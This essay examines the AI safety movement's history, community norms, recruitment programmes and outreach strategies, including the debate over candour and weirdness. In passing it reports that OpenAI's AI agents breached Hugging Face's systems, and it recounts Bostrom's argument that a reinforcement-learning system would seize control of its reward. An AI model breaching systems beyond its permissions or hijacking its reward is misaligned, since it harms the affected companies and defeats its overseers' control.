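# How Community Norms and Outreach Strategy Affect the Influence of the AI Safety Movement

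## The movement, its habits and its main strategies

The AI safety movement consists of people and organisations that work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy work or campaigning. Many of them worry most about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They fear that companies will build systems more capable than people and then lose control of them, or that somebody will use such systems to do enormous harm. The movement cannot remove these dangers alone, because governments write the laws and companies build the systems. Its success therefore depends largely on whether it can influence either.

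The AI safety movement is small relative to the scale of its claims. About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, according to a hand count, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. The total in 2022 was about 400. Both totals are probably too low, because many academics work on the same problems without calling it AI safety.

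### A short history

The movement began with ideas, many of them from the internet. In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the nonprofit that became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Later in the decade he wrote a long series of essays, and the forum LessWrong formed around them. The people around that forum make up the rationalist community, which prizes explicit reasoning, stated probabilities and long written argument. Meanwhile, the philosopher Nick Bostrom was running the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the research field back to these two thinkers. Bostrom held that superintelligent AI could turn out so well or so badly that research on aligning it with human values has to come before anyone builds it. Yudkowsky argues that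 any superintelligence built with current methods will escape control and kill everyone.

Much of the AI safety movement's money and many of its people came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025) treats the history of the two movements as one. Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, calls this history "very stylized". In his account, people worked out the main ideas in a first wave from 2005 to 2013. Oxford effective altruists and LessWrong writers read each other's work during this period; Ngo himself found effective altruism through a LessWrong post. In the second wave, people turned the ideas into institutions. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, became a separate organisation, Bostrom published his book *Superintelligence*,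 and people concerned about AI safety joined AI companies or helped to start them.

Ngo's third wave begins when events in this small community became world news. In November 2022, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was a major effective altruist donor, collapsed, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Open letters on AI risk, an international safety summit and the first government safety institutes followed in 2023. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, a late 2025 article in a newsletter on AI policy, lists President Biden's executive order of October 2023, the British AI Security Institute, and some of the testing and transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act as results achieved by the people working inside governments. President Trump later rescinded the order, and by the time of the article the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its act.

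Public campaigning started at almost the same time as government attention. PauseAI formed in 2023 to demand a pause in the development of the most capable AI systems. MIRI, the oldest organisation in the field, wound down its original research programme in 2024 and put its effort into persuading the public and policymakers. In 2025 a handful of activists went on hunger strike, and by 2026 people in the movement were funding election campaigns and training volunteers to question presidential candidates.

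Ngo thinks each wave called for different virtues. In the third wave, "having a big impact" is no longer a good enough aim, because someone who helps write a bad AI law may do massive harm, while a founder whose start-up fails only loses a company. But most of the movement's habits date from the first wave.

### The habits and the reasons for them

Members argue at length in writing. A typical LessWrong post works through premises, steps and likely objections over thousands of words, and commenters attack the weakest step. Defenders of this style say that nobody has yet seen the catastrophe the movement warns about, so the case for worrying about it has to rest on reasoning, which readers can check only if the writer spells it out. Ngo adds that the early movement needed "high-decoupling" people, meaning roughly that they would consider an idea on its own, regardless of convention or good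 manners.

People in the movement also put numbers on their beliefs. The best-known example is "p(doom)", a person's probability that AI ends in catastrophe, but they do the same for all sorts of other questions. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) begins its list of problems for a strategy summit with "What is p(crash)?", the chance that the leading AI companies lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter shared an estimate of 10 per cent from the AI model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Ngo told his audience to take his provocative slides at 80 per cent of the strength with which he presented them. People who do this say that numbers reveal disagreements hidden by phrases like "quite likely", and make it possible to check forecasts against what happens. They also want to give weight to small chances of enormous losses,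 which people tend to neglect in ordinary conversation.

The movement also has a private vocabulary, including "x-risk" for existential risk, "AIS" for AI safety, and "RSI" for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. These terms save time among people who already know the ideas behind them. Even those who want a wider movement find the habit hard to drop. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for taking up the public's concerns, yet it calls the movement's own concerns "x-risk-pilled".

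The AI safety movement tells people to check every argument, yet it relies heavily on a few figures, including Yudkowsky and Bostrom. The usual justification is that very few people have spent decades on the subject, and that newcomers who cannot judge the technical case do better to adopt a specialist's view than to trust a first impression. The risk is that the movement becomes insular, and there is some evidence of this among researchers. Roytburg and Miller collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or AI ethics (the study of present harms such as bias and unfairness) from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted the researchers by the keywords in their papers, and mapped who wrote with whom. Of the collaborations involving a safety researcher, 73.5 per cent were with another safety specialist. The equivalent figure for ethics researchers was only slightly lower, at 68.2 per cent, so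 some of this may be ordinary academic specialisation. The study also covers only people who publish at conferences, which excludes a good part of the movement.

Some of the movement's research is never published. In 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its new research private by default. Its researchers worried that a discovery about how powerful AI works could help somebody build it before anyone knew how to make it safe. They also expected to think more freely if they did not have to keep deciding what was fit to publish.

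The last habit, distrust of mass politics, matters most for what follows. Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, has said her group's protests are small because people who truly understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting". That is an organiser's impression, but Transformer has collected several reasons from people who hold back. The writer Anton Leicht expects crude slogans to take over any popular movement and confuse the policy debate with unworkable proposals. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works in AI, fears that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would overwhelm the movement with passionate people who misunderstand the problem, and cites the dispute over data centres' water use as an example. Others fear polarisation, with opinion splitting along party lines as it did on climate change in the United States.

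Ngo claims that environmentalists made climate change worse by blocking nuclear power, though he calls this claim somewhat controversial. He can imagine AI safety campaigners doing something comparable, for instance by burdening companies with rules that get in the way of safety techniques. This worry applies to acting at scale in general, since a badly drafted law from a well-connected expert would do the same damage.

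### Three strategies

An insider strategy, which activists call the "inside game", seeks influence through expertise, private access and jobs in governments and AI companies. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control, is one example. After OpenAI's AI agents breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside investigators, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Redwood's influence in such cases depends on its staff's expertise and on OpenAI's willingness to give them access. This strategy is attractive when a few hundred people make most of the decisions and the details are technical. Critics at Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements, describe the result as "expert-driven, slow-moving, and disconnected from broader public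 energy".

A public campaign strategy, or "outside game", seeks influence by organising public support and pressure from outside the institutions. PauseAI is an example. To explain why it is needed, the group cites a conference it held in the European Parliament, where a member told the organisers that she agreed with them but could not act without public support. PauseAI reports that it has built a presence in more than 15 countries, with thousands of supporters and volunteers, on $600,000 since 2023.

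In a broad coalition, groups that worry about AI for different reasons unite behind shared demands. The Pro-Human AI Coalition says it has more than 50 member organisations on four continents. Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a long-standing AI safety organisation, and Frank McCourt, the founder of Project Liberty. The coalition wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair", and the last two aims have little to do with extinction. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), an earlier effort of the same kind, drew an even more varied group. Its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America, alongside the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI.

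PauseAI's presence on that list shows that one organisation can follow more than one strategy. PauseAI US also describes itself as a big tent, open to people with any concern about AI. But it differs from a coalition because it asks all of them to support solutions it has already chosen, while a coalition has to negotiate its demands with partners who could leave.

### Three kinds of influence

People who argue about which strategy works often have different results in mind. Some mean recruitment, which covers who joins, gives time or money, and stays. Others mean credibility, or how readily outsiders such as voters, ministers and other scientists believe what the movement tells them. Still others mean policy, which covers what governments and companies do that they would not otherwise have done. Credibility often helps with recruitment and policy, but a choice that increases one kind of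 influence can reduce another.

Public First Action, an AI safety group active in American elections, is a type of nonprofit that need not name its donors. It has passed at least $5.5 million to super PACs, committees that may spend without limit on elections. The money may well help elect friendly legislators, and anonymity may make donors more willing to give. But one of the group's main demands is that AI companies be more transparent. Transformer, a publication that takes AI risk seriously, calls the arrangement ironic in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*. It is unclear whether many voters have noticed, and the damage to credibility may so far be limited to people who read campaign finance filings.

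### The position in late 2026

The public side of the movement now has more groups than a newcomer can easily track. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, published a roundup of them in November. The organisations wrote most of the entries themselves and nobody independently verified their claims, so the roundup is more useful as a directory than as evidence of what any group has achieved. Gates thinks grassroots groups have been "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field, and that money would be useful within weeks. Gates is not a neutral judge, having founded one such group and worked in it full-time, but the limited figures available also suggest underfunding. The Coefficient Giving grant supporting Redwood Research is $36 million, sixty times what PauseAI reports for its whole existence.

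Gates founded Humans in Control in January 2026. Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate campaign 350.org, took over as its director in August. Paid staff train volunteer leaders, who then recruit their own teams, mainly in states that vote early in the presidential primaries. The group hopes that the winner of the 2028 election will take meaningful action on AI in early 2029. In the longer run, it wants an international agreement banning the development of superintelligent AI without strong scientific evidence that people can control it. The group is unusually frank about how this could fail. It says the organising may grow too slowly for 2028, and people who care about jobs or child safety may not want to organise around loss of control.

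Other groups differ considerably in aim and maturity. Pull The Plug, a non-violent British group, wants the government to fund citizens' assemblies on AI and carry out their decisions. Its founders are concerned about industries, communities and the environment, and the group's *About Us* states that it is not anti-AI, so it may be better described as close to the movement than as part of it. Firebell barely exists yet. Grace (2026), in *Memo*, proposed it in November as a membership group whose members would endorse a statement that AI is an emergency and then "make noise" about it, which in some versions of the proposal would include ringing bells.

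Electoral money has grown faster than any of this. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes most AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million. Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that by mid-October 2026 the super PAC had disclosed a quarter with no new donations, while a new safety committee, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending.

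Far larger sums may follow. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, listed its shares in November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders say they will give away 80 per cent of their equity, about $112 billion at the listing price. That pledge is for charity in general, and AI safety may get only a small part of it. Fundraisers also hope for donations from Anthropic's employees, but many cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Chen suspects that the movement's established funders are also heavily exposed to AI company valuations, so a crash could shrink their funds as well as those of the new donors.

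More people in the movement now favour appealing to the public, but they still disagree about it. 80,000 Hours, an organisation that has mostly advised effective altruists on their careers, now urges ordinary people to press their politicians. Writing for the organisation in *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) argues that large majorities already want AI developed more carefully, but that the issue lacks salience, the importance people give an issue compared with others. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, describes colleagues who remain unconvinced. They worry about over-regulation and about a halt that might never end, and some of them treat the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". She thinks regulating too little is so much more dangerous that she gives the other worries little weight. Even those who want public support disagree about how to win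 it. Some have long feared that campaigns on jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance will push existential risk off the agenda, while Transformer reports that others hope these issues will lead politicians to take it up.

The movement's sharpest disagreement is over its ties to AI companies. Williams (2026) argues in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It* that effective altruists are too entangled with the industry and too willing to let AI systems inherit the future, and that "humanists" should lead instead. Humans in Control, which has faced the same question in its own fundraising, accepts donations from employees of the leading AI companies but not from their founders or top executives.

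## How community norms decide who joins and who stays away

Many people who work on AI safety took a similar route. They came across the idea, read about it, took a course or joined a university group, got a fellowship, and then looked for a job. People drop out at every stage. Some leave because they lose interest or lack the skills, and others because they dislike the movement's norms. People who like those norms tend to stay.

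### From first contact to a job

Many of the most prominent AI safety researchers trace their interest to Yudkowsky's writing, including his fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. Its hero reasons through problems at length, so it appeals to readers who would probably enjoy LessWrong anyway. Until recently, most academics reacted with suspicion. Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models at Harvard, compared it to what people feel towards "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion".

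People are now less likely to first encounter the movement through this material. Leaf, a programme for talented students, reports that half of its finalists had seen nothing from effective altruism, 80,000 Hours or a couple of similar sources in the previous three months. Older people are arriving too. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and 7 people on the hiring side. Five interviewees thought public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals well outside the movement, just as job losses in government and big technology companies were freeing many of them to move.

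The community's taste for long argument helps unknown writers get read. A student with no publications can post an objection on LessWrong and quickly get a careful reply, which rarely happens at an academic journal. People who earned their standing elsewhere benefit less. To join the Alignment Forum, a more selective site attached to LessWrong, a writer must earn "significant trust" from existing members, and the moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. A professor may have to start by posting on LessWrong, and one who already finds the site cultish may be reluctant to do so. Newcomers also have to learn the community's vocabulary before they can follow a discussion.

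Courses and university groups give people a schedule and others to read with. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, and more than 10,000 people have now taken its free online courses, which last 25 to 40 hours. This format suits people who like seminars and can spare the time. Taking part has also become a kind of qualification. ML4Good (2026), which runs bootcamps for about 20 people at a time, looks for applicants who have already taken a first step, such as a BlueDot course, a university group's events or some reading. This is a sensible test of interest, but it makes a good engineer who has never heard of these groups look less committed than a student who has spent a year in one.

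Admission becomes very competitive at the fellowship stage. MATS, a research fellowship, pairs about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. It received 878 completed applications for its seventh cohort and 2,210 for its tenth, which ran in summer 2026, according to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* (2026). About one applicant in twenty received an offer. About 26 per cent of the latest applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026), so the number of new applicants is smaller than the total suggests.

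MATS wants fellows who work on AI safety "for the right reasons", so it asked applicants to put a list of AI risks in order and scored each answer by how closely it matched a reference ordering. According to MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* (2026), 3.8 per cent of applicants in the lowest-scoring fifth ended up on a mentor's ranked list, compared with 15.1 per cent in the highest-scoring fifth. Someone using only these scores to guess which of two applicants a mentor had ranked would have been right about 65 per cent of the time. Using only the number of kinds of AI safety activity each applicant had done, they would have been right about 53 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

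Applicants who share the field's view of the risks are more likely to get into MATS, while a long list of past activities makes little difference. Agreement itself may not be the reason, because applicants who know the field well probably both give the expected ranking and write stronger applications. The score also cannot distinguish applicants who have never thought about the risks from those who have thought hard about them and disagree. The analysis recommends keeping the ranking question as a screen that takes little effort. Relying on it more heavily may lead MATS to turn away some of the people most likely to notice when the field is wrong.

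References have a similar effect. MATS's *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?* (2026) found that, among the references applicants supplied, those from AI safety organisations best predicted whether a mentor would rank the applicant. Applicants can usually get such a reference only if they have already worked with one of these organisations.

Employers apply much the same test less openly. In *New talent is coming to AI safety*, five of the seven people on the hiring side described questions about values that really tested familiarity with the movement: which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had joined, and whether they used its vocabulary. One senior professional went through eight stages in eight months for a job managing a small team. Seven of the 18 professionals had reached a point where they felt unable to carry on. Most of the 18 came forward after reading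 an earlier article on the same problem, so the sample probably overrepresents frustrated people.

Employers have reasons to be cautious. One organisation received 670 applications for a single role, and another found that candidates with impressive CVs did surprisingly badly in work trials. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had recently vetted applicants for his own team, told Transformer that hiring someone he knows is "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger from the internet. Some rejections also have little to do with norms. MATS held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, and found that highly selective hiring was keeping promising candidates out and that AI automation was raising the standard for candidates.

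There may be too few jobs. Weronika Żurek, who has reviewed the field's talent shortages, estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 people will finish research fellowships in 2026 (cited in Thomas-Walters, 2026, *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*). That is about twice the hand count of the movement's full-time workers. Even if the count missed half of them, the field would have to roughly double in size to employ one year's fellows. Żurek thinks the real shortages are of senior mentors, experienced operations staff, grantmakers and people who can build organisations, and many of those people would have to come from outside the field.

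### Who applies

Women made up about 24 per cent of the MATS applicants who stated their gender in the seventh cohort and about 31 per cent in the tenth, according to figures in MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* (2026). Once they apply, women do about as well as men. In the tenth cohort, 7.0 per cent of women and 8.3 per cent of men met the mentors' standard, a difference well within the margin of error, and in the seventh and ninth cohorts women did slightly better. Whatever keeps women away from this fellowship seems to act mostly before they apply, so a fairer review of applications would not change the balance much.

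Geography is harder to measure. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and AI ethics, of whom 47 per cent were in North America and 44 per cent in Europe. The survey recruited mainly through one conference, and 71 per cent of the sample worked in academia, so these figures are a rough guide at best. Still, a field spread evenly around the world would be very unlikely to produce a sample this concentrated in two regions. The survey also found that technical researchers collaborate across disciplines less than their colleagues and tend to see less value in research that studies people directly.

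### Deference and uniform opinion

Some people who work in the field also criticize these habits. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and asked each whether the community had made any big mistakes. Nine said it relied too much on theoretical argument, eight that it was insular, six that it communicated poorly with the wider world, and four that it showed too little independent thought.

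These figures are minimums because McLean counted only the people who raised a theme, and not every interview covered every theme. The eight who did not complain about theory may have agreed with the complaint, disagreed or never thought about it. The question also invited criticism, and its wording changed as the interviews went on. McLean warns readers to take the results lightly. A bigger limitation here is that all 17 interviewees had joined and stayed, so they could say what annoyed them but only guess what drove others away.

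Among those who called the movement insular, two thought it had been too quick to dismiss AI ethics, two wanted more contact with universities, two blamed jargon, and two thought its computer scientists undervalued other disciplines. Gillian Hadfield, one of the last two, argued that researchers treat "human values" as a fixed list that everyone shares, whereas social scientists would say that norms arise from people's interactions and keep changing. If she is right, the movement has been missing expertise on one of its central problems. Elmore suspected that the insularity was deliberate, because rationalists wanted to work with people who thought as they did.

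Evan Hubinger partly disagreed with the complaint about theory, pointing out that nobody had a capable general-purpose model to experiment on when MIRI was doing its most abstract work. He thinks the best work is now empirical. On this view, the early movement was right to attract people who liked abstract argument, but it kept favoring them after the problem had changed.

One reader of the results noticed that the complaints seem to fall into two opposing groups. The first is about too much theory, insularity and extreme language, and about the campaign for a pause. The second is about too little independent thought, distance from the AI companies and attention to policy. The reader was only guessing that the complaints come from two camps, and one person could hold views from both groups. But if the guess is right, the movement will lose some people whichever way it changes its norms, since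 language that reassures a machine learning professor, for example, may bore an activist.

The complaint about independent thought is the hardest for people inside the movement to answer. Ole Jorgensen suspected that many people defer "when they don't even realize they're deferring", and Alex Turner objected to "hero worship" of the movement's leading thinkers. As an example, Turner cited Bostrom's warning in *Superintelligence* against aligning a powerful AI by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. Bostrom argued that the system would learn to seize control of the reward. Turner thinks it is a mistake to treat this as inherent to the method, but readers who took the claim on trust would have had no reason to check it.

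One newcomer who defers to a specialist does little harm, but many people doing so can do damage if they then treat one another's views as independent evidence. If a hundred researchers take their view of a question from the same three people, their agreement is worth about three opinions, but the next newcomer and any minister who asks what the field thinks will mistake it for a hundred.

Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, describe how such agreement could sustain itself. They studied the movement's web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (roughly, the view that the far future matters enormously) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge.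 In their account, recruitment and research support each other. They illustrate this with an imagined computer science student whose ethics, career plans and technical reading all come from this community. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums.

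This seems right as a description of how one community can shape a career. The study does not settle whether AI safety is unusual in this respect, because it largely leaves out parallel communities such as AI ethics. A young physicist's teachers, reading and job offers also come from other physicists. If physics differs, it is because physicists face more outside checks, and Ahmed and colleagues worry because the movement's claims are gaining influence while critics still dispute them. The paper drew little response on LessWrong, the movement's main forum. It received three comments there, including one from a reader who could not find its main point, and none discussed the argument.

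### The case for recruiting narrowly

All this criticism assumes that the movement could have recruited more widely without losing something important. The best-known argument against this assumption is the "fidelity model", which Kerry Vaughan of the Centre for Effective Altruism set out in 2017. Vaughan argued that complex ideas degrade as they spread, and that some channels degrade them more than others. A good channel conveys many ideas in enough detail, reaches people in a setting where they are willing to think, and lets somebody correct their misunderstandings. A weekly discussion group meets these criteria much better than a headline does.

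A researcher might say that AI systems have a 10 per cent chance of escaping human control if companies keep training them in a certain way, and a headline might reduce this to "scientists expect robots to rebel". People who join because of the headline will repeat it, and outsiders will judge the movement by it. The damage is hard to undo, since few readers come back for a correction. Outreach through a narrow channel is slower, but in theory it produces people who could explain the idea to others. Mentors are also scarce, and time they spend on people who have misunderstood the problem leaves less for those who understand it.

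Fidelity as a goal assumes that the original idea was right. A discussion group that passes on Bostrom's reasoning faithfully also passes on his mistakes, and people who joined because they found the reasoning convincing are badly placed to find them. Narrow recruitment also tends to bring in people like the recruiters, so a field that starts out mostly male, Western and trained in computer science will stay that way. *Now What?*, an essay on building the field, objects to the tempting argument that anyone who brings in two people like themselves has doubled their impact, because if everyone did this, nobody would be left to do the actual work.

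Recruiters are also not very good at predicting who will do well, and strict selection is much less useful if it often excludes the wrong people. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's assessments of 60 junior researchers. The two who eventually did best had at first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". Similarly, Non-Trivial, another programme for young people, rejected 23 Leaf students but accepted them later, after they had done well at Leaf.

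One way to compare the two approaches is to multiply four numbers: how many people a channel reaches, what share of them join, what share of those stay, and how much each person who stays contributes on average. The narrow channel could be a set of university reading groups, and the broad one a series of popular videos. The figures below are invented.

| Invented figures | Narrow channel | Broad channel |
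|---|---|---|
| People reached | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| Share who join | 10% | 0.2% |
| Share of joiners who stay | 60% | 40% |
| Average contribution of those who stay | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Total contribution | 60 | 40 |

The narrow channel produces more total contribution, although the broad one leaves the movement with more people (80 against 60). This result depends on the assumption that a broad recruit contributes half as much as a narrow one. If a broad recruit contributes 0.75 times as much, the two channels tie, and above that the broad one produces more. An organiser can count viewers, joiners and people who are still around two years later. Contribution is much harder to measure, so people tend to fill in that row based on their existing beliefs about outsiders.

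An average also hides what people disagree about. If two of the 80 broad recruits have rare and badly needed skills, like a former senior civil servant's, and contribute 20 each, the broad total rises to 79. If instead four of the 80 do serious damage, worth minus 10 each, perhaps by getting a bad law passed, the total falls to minus 2. People who favour narrow recruitment mostly worry about recruits like the four, while people who favour broad recruitment mostly regret losing recruits like the two. Neither group has good data on how common such people are.

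Retention depends partly on the movement's own practices, as well as on the recruitment channel. If employers stopped testing candidates on vocabulary and event attendance, more of the broad recruits would presumably stay. Raising their retention from 40 to 60 per cent would be enough for a tie, even if their contribution stayed at 0.5. When a movement screens out unfamiliar people, their low retention therefore reflects the screening as well as the people themselves.

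### Would the recruits have come anyway?

The calculation also leaves out people who would have joined without any help. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports that 123 of the people who took the course (37 per cent) were later working more or less full-time on AI safety, up from 18 at the start. BlueDot compared what graduates said in 2024 with the career plans they had given in 2022, and estimated that all but 20 of the 105 newcomers would have joined the field without the course, though it says the course helped them find good opportunities faster.

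Most programmes disclose less. BlueDot now says on its website that 25 per cent of graduates land "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define "impactful". Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, examined 17 talent programmes and found that none had published a comparison with similar people who did not take part. Those that considered what would have happened without the programme relied on asking participants what they thought. Only two of the 17 gave a response rate for the survey behind their results.

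Participants' opinions are weak evidence of a fellowship's effect. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to the audit, cited a survey in which 78 per cent of respondents said that their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the fellowship. That figure is hard to interpret because "possibly" covers a wide range of likelihoods. Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen may well have found another way into the field, in which case the programme's results partly reflect how well it picks determined people.

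A programme can get someone a job without adding anyone to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired somebody just as good. In a survey of 123 alumni by MATS (2026), 32 credited the fellowship with improving their skills, but 30 named a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. These answers make it a serious worry that some alumni are only replacing equally good candidates. Better skills add to what the field can do, but a stronger CV mainly helps its owner beat other applicants, although it may save the employer some time.

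Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants who were narrowly accepted to a programme with those who were narrowly rejected. The two groups should be about equally able, so if many more of the accepted applicants were working in AI safety eighteen months later, much of the difference would be due to the programme. Most programmes already have the applicant scores they would need, but their cohorts are small, so they would probably have to pool their data.

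Kidd objected that MATS mainly aims to get talented people into the field sooner. That is a fair description, but it is a poor reason to avoid the study, since researchers could compare how long each group took to find a first job. A commenter with experience of ML4Good raised a harder problem. In a group of fifteen, the best three participants may achieve more than the other twelve together, and a study of borderline applicants would not cover those three. *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis* reports that the founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, said the organisation would not exist without MATS. If he is right, that one result could matter more than dozens of ordinary placements.

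Accounting for recruits who would have joined anyway could easily reverse the result of the invented example. Suppose that only a fifth of the narrow channel's recruits would not otherwise have joined, which is close to BlueDot's estimate for its own course. The channel's total would fall from 60 to 12. If the share were three fifths for the broad channel, because it reaches people who had never heard of the movement, its total would fall from 40 to 24, twice the narrow channel's. The three fifths is a guess, and the study of borderline applicants could not measure the actual share, because people who were put off at first contact never applied.

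## How candour, caution and strangeness affect credibility

An AI safety advocate who has half an hour with a minister must decide how much to say. Suppose she thinks that companies will probably kill everyone if they build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and that governments should stop them. If she says so, she risks sounding like a crank. She could instead talk about terrorists using AI to make bioweapons, a danger that she also believes in and that the minister will easily accept. That might lead to a useful law on bioweapons, but the minister would still not know what worries her most.

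### Weirdness as a budget

The best-known argument for caution comes from Peter Wildeford, an effective altruist, who argued in 2014 that people have a limited supply of "weirdness points" and should use them carefully. He reasoned that listeners who find one thing about a speaker odd tend to discount the rest. Someone who urges friends to give half their income to MIRI, become vegan, support open borders and sign up for cryonics (freezing the body after death in the hope of revival) will probably get nowhere with any of it, but might succeed by picking one. Wildeford also recommended dressing conventionally and favouring ordinary policies that are almost as good as radical ones. He suggested that effective altruists leave AI risk to MIRI and mention it less at 80,000 Hours. He was sceptical of his own evidence. Social psychologists have an older version of the idea, "idiosyncrasy credits",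 which people earn in a group by conforming and contributing, and use up when they deviate.

Suppose a listener will tolerate 10 points of strangeness from an advocate (the numbers are invented). The claim that AI may cause extinction adds 6 points, a call for a worldwide halt adds 3, and enthusiasm for cryonics adds 4. The advocate can talk about extinction and a halt and stay within the limit, at 9 points. If she also brings up cryonics, the total rises to 13 and the listener stops taking any of it seriously.

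Rationing unusual claims works only if an audience's tolerance for them is roughly fixed, and often it isn't. People earn tolerance by being famous, useful or right. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, can say things about extinction that would damage a junior official's credibility. A claim also sounds less strange as more people make it, so an advocate who loses some credibility by making it today may reduce the risk for later advocates.

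Expressing another unusual opinion does not always put off more people. *The economy of weirdness* gives the example of someone who advocates abolishing the minimum wage. Some listeners will like this person less and others more, and those who approve will mostly approve of other free-market views too. Suppose that three unusual opinions each put off half of an audience. If the reactions to each opinion are independent, only an eighth of the audience is left. If the same half dislikes all three, half is left, and it is probably keener than before. A movement looking for a few thousand committed volunteers could benefit from this, but one that needs a legislative majority probably could not.

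The idea of weirdness points can also hurt people who take it to heart. One effective altruist, who had always been a bit odd and insecure about it, described learning of the idea as a newcomer and concluding that every strange thing they did made the world worse. On this theory, people whose appearance or neurodivergence already strikes others as unusual would start with fewer points.

Even if advocates have a limited budget for strange claims, that gives them no reason to hide their main worry. An advocate who thinks extinction matters most should talk about that and keep her other unusual views to herself. Softening the main claim makes sense only if listeners would find it too strange even on its own, or if a milder claim would achieve nearly as much. People who favour candour mostly dispute that either condition holds, and many of them are happy to leave out their side opinions.

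### The case for saying it plainly

PauseAI has a rule against "tactical self-censorship". Some organisations play down their worries, or don't push for the policies they think necessary, because they fear losing credibility. PauseAI's *Communication Strategy* says the group cannot do the same, because if everyone did, nobody would be left to tell the truth.

*Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (Leahy and Alfour, 2023) makes the fullest complaint about hedging. Leahy and Alfour had met many people who privately thought AI development should stop, considered this politically impossible, and publicly supported something milder. The main example was the responsible scaling policy, under which a company promises stronger safeguards as its models become more capable. When Leahy and Alfour argued for a halt, they kept hearing that they were a minority even within the AI safety community. Officials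 who go by public statements will naturally conclude the same, which makes the next person who calls for a halt look more extreme. Widespread hedging can therefore create the climate of opinion that people give as their reason for hedging.

Leahy and Alfour call this lying, and several readers objected. One pointed out that someone who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, so long as they don't deny wanting $20. Another reply to *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* quotes someone who would slow AI development considerably if they ran the United States, but who mostly wants safety standards because international coordination is so weak. This person's moderate position is sincere. The objections are right about the word "lying", but an official still cannot tell sincere moderates from people who secretly want a halt unless both say what they would do if politics allowed it.

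MIRI decided to speak bluntly as a matter of policy in May 2024, when it announced that it wanted to persuade the major powers to shut down development of the most capable AI systems worldwide. Advisers had told its staff to stay within respectable opinion and save their credibility. MIRI declined, partly because other organisations were already taking that approach, and many of those organisations' employees privately agreed with MIRI. It also thinks that audiences can tell when someone is manipulating them, and that only the full message could motivate measures as drastic as a worldwide shutdown. It accepts that people may take it less seriously or stop inviting it for a while.

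These reasons support having some blunt organisations more than they support every organisation being blunt. If every group spoke like MIRI, there would be no gap for MIRI to fill. The point about drastic measures also applies only to groups that want such measures. A legislator can vote for safety reporting without believing that anyone will die, but is unlikely to vote to close an industry without that belief.

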